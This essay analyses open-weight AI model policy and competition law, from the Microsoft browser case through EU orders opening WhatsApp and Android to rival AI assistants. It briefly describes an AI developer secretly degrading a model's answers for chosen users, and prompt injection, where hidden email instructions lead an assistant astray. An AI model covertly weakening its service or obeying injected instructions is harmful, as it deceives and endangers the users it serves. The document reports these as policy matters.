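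The signatories support this with the security record of open-source software, but the comparison is poor. A fix for a hole in Linux protects everyone who installs it. If an open model turns out to write malicious software, its developer can publish a better-behaved version, but attackers will keep the old one. The argument that defenders need access is much stronger and does not depend on Linux. Saxe's example in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* supports both sides. He complained that Z.ai's open model let attackers run long hacking tasks where nobody could stop them, while defenders could not use Anthropic's best model.

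On 27 July 2026 Dario Amodei responded to the letter in a statement on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company had never asked for a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous abilities "a public good". In his view, banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals and would mainly protect American AI companies from competition. He asked instead for limits on selling advanced chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would have to be worldwide, so China would need to agree to them.

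Amodei disputes the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. His main example is biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while making and distributing a vaccine takes years even when all goes well. Defenders can fix a software weakness within days of learning about it, although many organisations are slow to install the fix. Openness could therefore improve computer security while making biological attacks harder to defend against.

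Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, replied that the company "Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good". The criticism is fair for two of the three measures. If Amodei is right that distillation and American chips keep Chinese developers within months of the leaders, restricting both would weaken the best open models and help Anthropic. The third measure, testing, is different because Amodei would apply it to Anthropic's own models and exempt less capable ones, such as those from universities and startups.

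Amodei and the signatories disagree less than the quarrel over the letter suggests. Both oppose a ban, and both want legal remedies for unlawful distillation. Both also want models evaluated, but Amodei wants tests before release, while the signatories want protections to follow "real and demonstrated harms". Waiting for harm is sensible if the maker can withdraw the product, but much riskier if the product stays in circulation for good. Still, a rule that stops a harmless model also has a downside.

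### What testing could settle

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, four days before Moonshot was due to publish the model's weights. It found that K3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far, but well behind the leading models. On 41 tasks based on real weaknesses in the software that runs programs inside Google's Chrome browser, K3 never managed to run an attacker's own instructions, the most serious result. The best American models, tested with their safeguards off, did so on 20 of the 41 tasks on average. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and in one of ten attempts it completed an entire simulated attack on a company network.

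Tests like these can show what an open model can do, how far it is behind closed ones, and whether its safeguards work. AISI found in July that the best open models it had tested were four to seven months behind at hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. That gap is the time defenders have to prepare, if they can use the better closed models first. Tests can also show how much an attack costs. One long run on a simulated network cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model got less far.

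Test results go out of date quickly. In August Z.ai announced that GLM-5.3 had scored 84.5 per cent on a test of finding known weaknesses, higher than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By the end of September Anthropic warned that the model rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking, Ruberry reports. Any reassurance from K3's results lasted about two months. Testers of an open-weight model also need to try removing its safeguards and training it further, because users will do both.

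Laboratory tests cannot show whether attackers or defenders gain more once a model is public, because that depends on who downloads it, how quickly organisations repair their systems, and what attackers could already do without it. AISI and CAISI's simulated network, for example, had no defenders working against the attack. Tests also cannot determine how much danger is acceptable. Two equally dangerous models might deserve different decisions if one is closed, because its developer can watch how people use it and reverse the decision to release it. Giving security partners early access, as Z.ai did, lets defenders start first but only postpones the decision about public release.

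### AI that helps to build AI

Followers in the 1980s and 1990s had time to catch up. Compaq copied the BIOS in months and sold machines with it for years, and Linux needed two decades to dominate supercomputing. A PC did relatively little to help IBM design the next one, but an AI model can do much of the work of building its successor. A developer that used its best model this way might get too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

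Open models' lag behind closed ones would matter more if AI research sped up. Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months, and that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. Closed models can therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). If faster AI research cut the doubling time to one month and open models were still 4.4 months behind, closed models could handle tasks about 21 times as long (2^4.4). A customer who might not notice the current gap in daily work would notice the larger one.

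Developers behind the leaders can use AI for research too. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba used Claude to collect training data, help build its training systems and study new model designs. As long as leading developers sell their best models, their competitors will get some of the benefit, which is presumably why Anthropic tried to limit Fable 5's help with building rival models. Mozilla also found that open models were improving faster than closed ones, with a doubling time of 3.9 months. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months, though such short trends often don't last.

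Rapid self-improvement would therefore make some precedents less useful than others. The history of clones and challengers would be a poor guide to a market whose leader kept getting further ahead. The leader might also stop selling its best model and keep it for its own research, so customers could not switch to it or be locked in to it. But they would still buy older models and products built around them, and switching costs and the price of cloud computing would affect those purchases much as they do now. The leader would also need chips to test its ideas, so it would still depend on suppliers that sell to its rivals.

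## What have competition authorities done about closed platforms since IBM?

An AI developer that rents computers from a competitor depends on a rival for something it needs, as makers of tape drives once depended on IBM. American courts gave IBM's competitors little help, and European authorities obtained only a modest undertaking from IBM. Since then, authorities and private companies have brought stronger cases against Microsoft, Google and Apple.

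### Microsoft and the browser

In the late 1990s Windows ran on more than nine in ten PCs with Intel-compatible processors. It kept that share through a strong network effect, since users chose Windows for its many programs and developers wrote for Windows because it had the most users. The trial judge in the American case against Microsoft counted more than 70,000 programs for Windows and about 12,000 for the Macintosh.

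Netscape's web browser, Navigator, threatened this advantage. Programmers could write software that used the browser's functions instead of Windows functions, and Navigator ran on Windows, the Macintosh and Unix. Sun's Java offered something similar. If enough programs worked this way, customers could change operating systems without losing their software.

Microsoft gave its browser, Internet Explorer, away and made Netscape Navigator harder to distribute. It forbade PC makers to remove Internet Explorer's icon, and it gave internet providers such as AOL a place on the Windows desktop if they promoted its browser. It misled developers who used its Java tools into writing programs that ran only on Windows. It had also threatened to stop making Office for the Macintosh, and the 1997 agreement that helped keep Apple in business required Apple to make Internet Explorer the default browser. The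 courts ruled that this agreement was one of Microsoft's illegal acts.

The Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft in May 1998. Two years later the trial judge ordered the company to split into an operating-system company and an applications company. In June 2001 an appeals court threw out the split and removed the judge because he had talked privately to reporters during the case. But it unanimously upheld the main finding, that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly. The government had to show only that Navigator and Java were real threats and that Microsoft's conduct could reasonably have helped to preserve the monopoly, not that either product would have replaced Windows. A stricter rule would have rewarded monopolists for eliminating threats early, since nobody can prove what a product would have become if it had survived.

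The Justice Department, under a new administration, settled with Microsoft in November 2001, and another judge approved the terms a year later. The settlement let PC makers install and display rival browsers without retaliation. It also required Microsoft to disclose the interfaces that its own browser and similar programs used in Windows, and to license the rules by which Windows PCs communicated with its servers. Microsoft took so long to document those rules properly that the court extended the settlement, which ended in 2011.

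None of this revived Netscape. Navigator's share of browser use had fallen from above 80 per cent in January 1996 to 55 per cent in November 1997, and Internet Explorer had about 90 per cent of the market by the time the decree took effect. Windows also kept its lead on PCs.

### Europe's order to disclose server interfaces

Sun complained to the European Commission in December 1998 that Microsoft would not provide the information Sun's servers needed to work with Windows PCs as smoothly as Microsoft's own did. In March 2004 the Commission fined Microsoft €497 million and gave it 120 days to disclose the interfaces, the same period that IBM had accepted in 1984.

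European law normally lets a dominant firm keep its inventions to itself. A refusal to share is illegal only in exceptional circumstances, when rivals cannot compete without the information, the refusal threatens to eliminate effective competition and hold back products that customers want, and the firm has no good justification. Microsoft argued, much as IBM had, that disclosure would give away its research. The EU's second-highest court rejected this argument in September 2007 because the information competitors needed to communicate with Windows would not reveal how Microsoft had written it.

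By then Microsoft had spent three years arguing about the price. It had first asked for up to 6.85 per cent of a licensee's revenue from the products concerned, covering both the information and the related patents. At that rate, a firm with €50 million of such sales would have paid about €3.4 million a year. In October 2007 Microsoft cut the charge for the information to a single payment of €10,000, with an optional patent licence at 0.4 per cent. The Commission later fined it another €899 million for the earlier prices, and a court reduced that fine to €860 million.

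The cheap licence had a lasting effect because programmers could build on the interfaces. Samba, a free program that lets Linux computers share files with Windows PCs, obtained the documentation in December 2007 and could later take over some of the central functions of a Windows server. The other half of the 2004 decision, which required Microsoft to offer a version of Windows without its media player, had almost no effect. Microsoft sold that version at the same price, so customers had no reason to want it, and hardly anyone ordered it.

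### Android in Europe

In July 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion for three practices involving Android phones: tying its search app and browser to its app store, paying manufacturers and phone companies not to install rival search apps, and forbidding manufacturers to sell phones with unapproved versions of Android. The Commission ordered Google to end these practices but let the company decide how.

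Google began charging European manufacturers for its apps, reportedly up to $40 a phone, and offered them separate payments for installing Search and Chrome. If the payments matched the charge, a manufacturer that installed everything was no worse off than before, and one that left out Google's search app lost money. From 2020, new phones also showed their owners a list of search engines to choose from. Google at first auctioned places on the list to its competitors. It still has the great majority of mobile searches in Europe.

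In September 2022 the EU's second-highest court upheld most of the decision but found that the Commission had not proved its case on the payments. It cut the fine to €4.125 billion. In June 2025 an adviser to the EU's highest court recommended rejecting Google's final appeal.

### Epic v. Apple

In August 2020 Epic Games added its own payment system to the iPhone version of its game Fortnite. Apple removed the game, and Epic sued, arguing that the iPhone was a market of its own in which Apple had a monopoly over selling apps and taking payments.

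Epic's argument against Apple was about lock-in. A customer who knows about Apple's rules before buying can choose an Android phone, so Epic had to show that customers did not know about the rules or could not take them into account. The courts decided that Epic had not shown this. Apple won on every federal claim, but in 2021 the trial judge found that it had broken California's law on unfair competition by forbidding developers to tell users in their apps about cheaper ways to pay, and ordered it to allow links to outside websites.

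Apple allowed the links but charged a commission of 27 per cent on purchases made through them, or 12 per cent for some developers. On a $10 purchase, Apple's usual 30 per cent commission was $3. Through a link, Apple took $2.70 and a payment company charging 4 per cent took 40 cents, so the developer paid $3.10, 10 cents more than without the link. In April 2025 the judge held Apple in contempt and barred any commission on such purchases. In December 2025 an appeals court upheld the contempt finding but allowed Apple to seek some payment. Law360's *Supreme Court's Apple App Store Pause Lifted After 24 Hours* reports that Apple has since proposed 15 per cent.

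Apple asked the Supreme Court to decide whether a company can be in contempt over a commission that a court order never mentioned, and whether an order won by Epic alone can protect every developer (Tsai, 2026, *Apple Asks Supreme Court to Review Epic Ruling*). The court agreed in June 2026 to hear the appeal (Constantin, 2026, *Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal over App Store contempt finding*) and will hear arguments in January 2027 (AppleInsider, 2026, *Supreme Court won't hear Apple & Epic's case until January 2027*). In November 2026, 32 states, the District of Columbia, Spotify and Microsoft supported Epic (Levytam, 2026, *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal*).

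Epic did much better against Google than against Apple, although Android is the more open platform. A jury found in December 2023 that Google had illegally protected its app store, and the Supreme Court has declined to hear Google's appeal. Google had signed agreements with phone makers and game developers to discourage rival stores, and Epic could show these to the jury. Apple makes its own phones, so it didn't need such agreements. American law is therefore harder on a company that opens a platform and then restricts it than on one that never opened it. This might give an AI developer a reason not to sell access to its best model.

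### The American suit against Apple

The Justice Department sued Apple in March 2024 on a theory close to the one it had used against Microsoft. It accused Apple of blocking or weakening products that would make it easier to leave the iPhone. Its examples were apps that combine many services, games streamed over the internet, messages to Android phones, and other firms' smartwatches and payment apps. All of these would work much the same on any phone, as programs written for Navigator would have worked on any computer.

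Apple replied that it may design its products as it likes and need not help its rivals. In June 2025, fifteen months after the government sued, a federal judge in New Jersey refused to dismiss the case. The judge decided only that what the government accused Apple of doing, if true, could be illegal.

### The Digital Markets Act

In addition to bringing separate cases, the European Union passed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which sets rules in advance for the largest platforms, called gatekeepers. The main obligations took effect in March 2024. Apple must allow other app stores and let developers direct customers to other ways of paying. Gatekeepers must also give other companies free access to the features of a phone's operating system that their own products use, and the largest messaging services must connect with smaller ones on request. Fines can reach 10 per cent of worldwide revenue.

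Apple again complied in a way that discouraged outsiders. *"Security vs. Interoperability" Arguments* (Landis, Bietti and Park, 2026) describes its early terms for apps distributed outside its store. Developers owed €0.50 for each user's first installation in a year, beyond the first million. A free app with three million users would have cost its developer €1 million a year. Apple has since revised these terms. In April 2025 the Commission fined it €500 million for restricting what developers could tell customers about other offers.

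Rules about specific technical features have produced clearer results. Apple reserved the iPhone's contactless payment chip for its own wallet until a separate antitrust case led it to open the chip to other companies in Europe in 2024. By the end of that year, the Norwegian payment service Vipps was offering a rival to Apple's wallet. Apple also had to let browsers in the EU use engines other than its own.

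In April 2026 the Commission reviewed the DMA and saw no need to amend it for AI. The law already lists virtual assistants among the services it can regulate, but the Commission has never designated one, as Constantin's *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed* (2026) points out.

### Google search and the first AI remedies

The first big American antitrust remedy to cover AI products came from a case about search. In August 2024, federal judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly by paying Apple, other phone makers and browser developers to make Google the default search engine. Google spent $26.3 billion on these payments in 2021. Few users change the default, and a rival without users lacks the data it needs to improve.

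The US government wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta refused to order the sale, explaining that "the emergence of GenAI changed the course of this case" because companies such as OpenAI, unlike traditional search engines, had the money and users to compete with Google. He banned exclusive contracts for Search, Chrome and the Gemini chatbot so that Google could not repeat with AI what it had done with search. He also ordered Google to share some of its search index and data about users' behaviour with qualified competitors, which can include AI companies. OpenAI had testified that it asked Google for access to search results in 2024 and that Google refused.

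Google may still pay to be the default, though the final terms limit each such contract to a year. A browser developer can now take Google's money for search and also promote ChatGPT. But a startup still has to outbid Google for the default. Both sides appealed early in 2026.

### The FTC on cloud and AI partnerships

In January 2025 the staff of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*. The commission had used its power to demand documents about Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic.

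The cloud companies received shares of revenue or profit, some rights to be consulted, and in some cases exclusivity. The AI developers agreed to spend much of the money on their investor's cloud service. If a cloud company invests $4 billion and the developer must spend $3 billion of it there, the developer has $1 billion to spend freely. The investor provides the rest as computing, which costs it less than $3 billion to supply, and the developer builds its systems around one supplier.

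The staff warned that such terms could make it more expensive for developers to change clouds, leave less computing power for others, and give the investors confidential information about competing products. They did not find that anyone had broken the law and proposed no remedy. Both developers have since found more suppliers. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to host OpenAI in stages, and Anthropic uses all three big cloud companies. The partnerships may still be harmful, but the exclusivity was less durable than the staff feared.

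### xAI's suit against Apple and OpenAI

In August 2025 Elon Musk's companies xAI and X Corp sued Apple and OpenAI in Texas. They alleged a conspiracy to monopolise the markets for smartphones and AI chatbots, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk's X Corp, SpaceXAI resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026). Apple had built ChatGPT into the iPhone's operating system. The plaintiffs said this gave OpenAI a stream of users' requests that no rival could match, and protected Apple from all-purpose apps that would make phones interchangeable.

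Apple and OpenAI replied that their agreement was never exclusive. In January 2026 Apple chose Google's Gemini to power a new version of its assistant, Siri, which supports their claim but helps xAI very little. In September 2026 xAI dropped its claims against Apple and kept those against OpenAI. The settlement terms are secret, and AppleInsider's *OpenAI won't get to see terms of settlement between Apple and SpaceXAI* (2026) reports that the judge refused to show them even to OpenAI. So no court has decided whether a phone maker may favour one chatbot.

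### WhatsApp and Android in Europe

European regulators have moved faster on the same question. Meta's new terms for businesses on WhatsApp shut out other companies' general-purpose AI assistants and left only its own. When the European Commission began to investigate, Meta offered to let rivals back in for a fee. On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore the earlier access until the investigation ends or until June 2029 (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Teresa Ribera, who runs EU competition policy, said the fee was too high for competitors to survive.

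Meta said it would appeal, and complained that OpenAI and other very large companies would now get for free a service that ordinary European businesses pay for. This is a fair objection to the price. The Commission could have set a reasonable fee, as eventually happened with Microsoft's server interfaces, but the argument over Microsoft's fee took three years. The Commission published its full decision in October, rejecting Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that their traffic strained its systems, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

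On 16 July 2026 the European Commission used the Digital Markets Act to order Google to open Android to rival AI assistants and share search data with competitors (Stan 2026, *EU forces Google to open Android under Digital Markets Act*). Other assistants must get the same access to the phone as Google's Gemini. Google has until January 2027 to share the search data and until July 2027 to open Android (Telecompaper, *Google given a year to open up Android to other AI assistants*).

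### How an AI developer could foreclose its own customers

All these disputes are about access to users. An AI developer can also control access to the model itself. Anthropic sells its models to makers of coding tools, such as Cursor, and competes with them through its own tool, Claude Code. It could favour Claude Code by giving the others slower answers, tighter limits or fewer features.

Suppose a developer earns $5 a month from each customer of a rival tool that runs on its model, and $15 from each customer of its own tool. If it gives the rival poorer service that drives away 100 customers, it loses $500 a month. It earns an extra $600 if 40 of them switch to its own tool, for a net gain of $100, but only $300 if 20 do, for a net loss of $200. The developer does even worse if the rival can move to another company's model, because it then loses the rival's business and few customers change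 tools. Foreclosure is therefore most profitable against customers who are locked in.

Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, turns this trade-off into a formula for the gap between the service a developer gives its own product and the service it gives its rivals, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

gap = (1/*γ*) × {*α* · *m* · *s*₀ · [(1 − *s*₀) + *s*] − *p* · *ρ* · *η* / *q*}

The part before the minus sign is what the developer gains by taking users from rivals. It depends on how much an application's quality owes to the model (*α*), the profit margin on the developer's own product (*m*), and the shares of users held by that product (*s*₀) and by each rival (*s*). The part after it is the income the developer loses when poor service drives rivals away. It depends on the price rivals pay (*p*), how likely they are to enter the market (*ρ*), how sensitive that likelihood is to quality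 (*η*), and the quality they now receive (*q*). The cost of providing good service is *γ*.

For Google, Besanson sets *α* at 0.8, *m* at 0.4, *p* at 0.15, *ρ* and *η* at 0.5 and *γ* at 1, with 20 rivals, and reports a gap of 0.27. With those values, the formula gives a gap of at most about 0.05, which is below the 0.1 that Besanson proposes as a trigger for regulation. The gain is largest when Google's product has half the users and each rival has 2.5 per cent, which makes it 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.025) = 0.084. The lost income is smallest when rivals receive the best possible service, which makes it 0.15 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0375.

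Despite this mistake, the argument is right that a developer has more reason to discriminate when its own product is profitable and its customers have nowhere else to go. But there is little support for the ranking of companies by risk, or for Besanson's estimate that discrimination costs $35 billion to $95 billion a year. Besanson calls these figures illustrative and says most of the inputs are matters of judgement.

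There is little evidence of foreclosure. Besanson found no public sign in April 2026 that Anthropic gave Claude Code better service than its competitors. Developers had complained that Claude Opus 4.6 was getting worse, but Anthropic denied deliberately diverting computers from it, and a shortage of capacity would have looked the same from outside. Open refusals of access are easier to document. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of the direct access that Windsurf, another coding tool, had to its models, after reports that OpenAI would buy the company. One of Anthropic's founders said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 showed that a developer can weaken a model's answers for chosen users without telling them, although those limits concerned building AI models, not applications.

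Besanson describes two more ways a developer can foreclose competitors. It can treat everyone equally until its customers have built their products around its model, and then favour itself. It can also keep its best model for selected partners. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to about twelve partners, which left out roughly 95 per cent of its paying customers. Besanson treats this restriction as a legitimate safety measure because the partners included Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic, and because Anthropic explained its reasons and promised wider release once it had better safeguards.

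### Is security a good reason to stay closed?

When authorities order a company to open its platform, the company nearly always replies that doing so would be unsafe. Landis and colleagues examined this defence in fourteen European cases where authorities had required some form of interoperability, and in a related case about Meta's messaging services. They sorted the arguments by what the company would have to do.

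An *engineering* concern arises when two systems have never worked together and somebody must build a safe connection. The main example is encrypted messaging, where WhatsApp and a smaller service must agree on how to exchange keys and messages without letting anyone read them on the way. Researchers have not solved every part of this problem. A *vetting* concern arises when the connection already exists and the company must decide whom to let in, as with app stores. This is a decision about how much risk to accept, and the company's technical expertise does not entitle it to decide for everyone. In a *hybrid* case, the company must open a function it had kept for its own products and also decide who may use it. Landis and colleagues consider these cases the most dangerous for competition, because the company can delay rivals at both stages while selling a competing product.

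Competition authorities then ask how openness affects the company's income, whether its security argument suits that income, what it would have to change, and what compromises it already makes. The last question is often the most revealing. Apple says iPhone users need protection from apps sold outside its store, but it has always let Macintosh owners install programs from the web, adding only a quick automated check in recent years. Apple also encrypted messages between iPhones but not those between iPhones and Android phones. Encrypting them would have protected its own customers, but it would also have removed a reason to buy an iPhone.

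Google has both commercial and security reasons to resist the order to open Android to rival assistants. It sells a competing assistant, and it would have to do real work to build the interfaces and check who uses them. An assistant that can read messages and operate apps is also dangerous, because a stranger can hide instructions in an email and the assistant may follow them. But Gemini is vulnerable to the same attack, and Google has accepted that risk for its own product. Google can reasonably require other developers to meet the standard Gemini meets, and the Commission can reasonably ask Google to publish that standard.

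Rival chatbots were already running on WhatsApp when Meta changed the terms, so the case is closer to one purely about vetting, and Meta's technical argument is weak.

The defence is stronger when the product is a dangerous model, which can harm people who never bought it. A developer that limits such a model may be protecting both the public and its own business. A useful test is whether it excludes customers because they are dangerous or because they compete with it. Limits on hacking and biology pass this test fairly easily. Fable 5's limits on AI research are harder to judge. Anthropic could argue that faster AI research is itself dangerous, but it continued to do that research, and at first it hid the limits from the people they affected.

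Landis and colleagues do not say when openness is worth the risk, which they regard as a decision for policymakers. Their evidence comes mostly from Apple and from what companies said in public, so companies may have had better arguments in private.

### Proposals for AI

Besanson proposes rules that would work much like the Microsoft decree. A regulated developer would have to give outside firms service about as good as its own products receive, offer similar terms to similar customers, record when its assistant steers users to its own services, and publish its reasons for restricting a model. Auditors could check the service by sending the same request through the developer's own product and its API at the same time of day, and comparing speed, errors and limits over several months. The comparison would never be exact, because a finished product adds its own instructions and search tools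 to the model. Besanson therefore allows some difference, and also argues that a complete ban on favouring one's own products would discourage investment.

Portability rules help customers leave a supplier instead of policing how it treats them. The EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, gives cloud customers a right to switch providers and, from 12 January 2027, is due to ban charges for switching. An equivalent for AI would let a company export its assistant's memory, its written procedures and the records of its agents' work in a form that a rival supplier's product could read.

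Such a rule would lower prices even for customers who stay. For a customer who looks two years ahead and could pay a rival 80 a year, cutting the switching cost from 50 to 10 lowers the current supplier's maximum price from 105 to 85 a year. But the rule would cover only what somebody has written down. A company that has trained a closed model further on its own examples could take the examples with it but not the improved model, and its employees' habits wouldn't transfer either. Xu and colleagues' warning also applies, because a supplier that expects to lose its customers has less reason to offer them a low price at the start.

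### Do remedies come in time?

| Case | Start | Order | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| US v. Microsoft | Suit, May 1998 | Decree, November 2002 | 4½ years |
| Microsoft's server interfaces (EU) | Complaint, December 1998 | Order, March 2004; affordable licence, October 2007 | Almost 9 years to the licence |
| Android (EU) | Formal investigation, April 2015 | Decision, July 2018 | 3 years |
| US v. Google (search) | Suit, October 2020 | Remedies, September 2025 | 5 years |
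| Epic v. Apple | Suit, August 2020 | Order, September 2021; Supreme Court hearing, January 2027 | More than 6 years so far |
| AI assistants on WhatsApp (EU) | Formal investigation, December 2025 | Temporary order, June 2026 | 6 months |
| AI assistants on Android (EU) | DMA proceedings, January 2026 | Order, July 2026, to take effect by July 2027 | 18 months to the deadline |

The judges in the Microsoft appeal wrote in 2001 that "six years seems like an eternity in the computer industry". AI changes even faster, and any model on sale when a five-year case begins will be obsolete when it ends. Besanson estimates that antitrust cases take five to ten years and so treats them only as a supplement to standing rules.

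There is a good argument for authorities to leave AI models alone, because the leading model changes several times a year and customers can correct a mistake faster than a court can. The argument is weaker for the places where people find those models. Google has been the default search engine on the iPhone for most of two decades, through many generations of both products. If a chatbot gets a similar position on phones or in messaging apps, better models elsewhere may not displace it. The European orders on WhatsApp and Android both concern positions of that kind.

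The Commission issued the WhatsApp order before any final finding that Meta broke the law, so the order may prove unjustified. If Meta eventually wins, it will have carried its competitors' traffic free for up to three years. If the Commission had waited and Meta had lost, some of those competitors might have gone out of business. Waiting would have been the harder mistake to reverse, because Meta can afford to carry the traffic and nobody can bring back a failed company. This reasoning supports temporary orders that require very large companies to provide access that already existed. It is less persuasive when an order would require a company to build something new.

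### Did the Microsoft case help later entrants?

People who want early action on AI often credit the Microsoft case with making room for Google and for Apple's revival. The iPod became a mass product only after Apple made its iTunes software for Windows, and the Justice Department argued in its 2024 complaint against Apple that this would have been harder without the Microsoft decree. Bill Gates gave similar evidence in 2019, when he said that people would be using Windows phones instead of Android if the case had not distracted Microsoft. Gates had an obvious interest in blaming the government for a commercial failure, but Microsoft's managers did spend years under legal supervision while phones and web services were developing.

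The decree also helped Google in one documented case. In 2007 Google complained that Windows Vista favoured Microsoft's program for searching a computer's own files, and Microsoft agreed to let users choose another. But desktop search never mattered much to Google's business. Small software firms also patented more after the settlement, which is broader evidence of the decree's effect, but these firms sold to businesses and were not the companies that went on to lead the industry.

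The opposing argument is that the web, rather than the decree, weakened Microsoft's hold on other companies. A search engine or online shop runs on its owner's computers and customers need only a browser, so controlling Windows gave Microsoft little power over such businesses. Google was already growing quickly before the court approved the decree. The decree also left Internet Explorer in place, and it kept about 90% of the browser market for several years afterwards. Mozilla's Firefox, built on code Netscape had published, took users from it mainly by being better.

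Defenders of the case can reply that the decree mattered because of this dominance. With nine-tenths of browsers, Microsoft could have made Google slow or awkward to use, and it may have held back because government lawyers were watching. Nobody can know what it would have done without the decree. But it did make its own search engine the default in Internet Explorer, a milder tactic that the decree did not prevent, and most people used Google anyway.
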